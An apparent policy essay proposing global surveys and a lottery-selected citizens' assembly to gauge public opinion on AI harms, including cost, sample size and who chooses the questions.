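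The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues already work somewhat like a standing survey, but they reach few people who rarely use AI. A stronger version would ask the same questions every year, put loss of control and job losses on the same list, and interview people face to face where many are offline. This version would cost much more than an online panel, though adding questions to an existing survey, such as Gallup's World Poll, could keep the cost down.

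Organisers of an assembly choose people by lottery and give them time to hear experts and discuss. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change before that year's UN climate conference. An AI assembly of the same size, with places in proportion to population, would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans, while most countries would have nobody. Its votes would also be an imprecise measure of opinion, since even a perfect random sample of 100 has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points. An assembly would therefore work best alongside a survey, which is better at measuring opinion, and could concentrate on producing reasons and proposals.

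Whoever chooses the questions has a lot of power over the results. A technology company would probably ask how AI assistants should behave, and a campaign group might ask about extinction. The UN panel could write balanced briefing materials, but people from several regions should choose the topics. Some governments may also refuse to let independent researchers ask their citizens about surveillance or military AI, which would leave the largest gaps in the data where people have most reason to worry.

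An assembly without influence can do harm, because governments could cite it as proof that they had consulted the public and then ignore its recommendations. As Schmidt argued, a good procedure can't replace real input. Requiring the Global Dialogue's co-chairs to answer each recommendation in writing would be a modest safeguard. They could try this with a small assembly before the May 2027 session, when governments will discuss which harms to put first.
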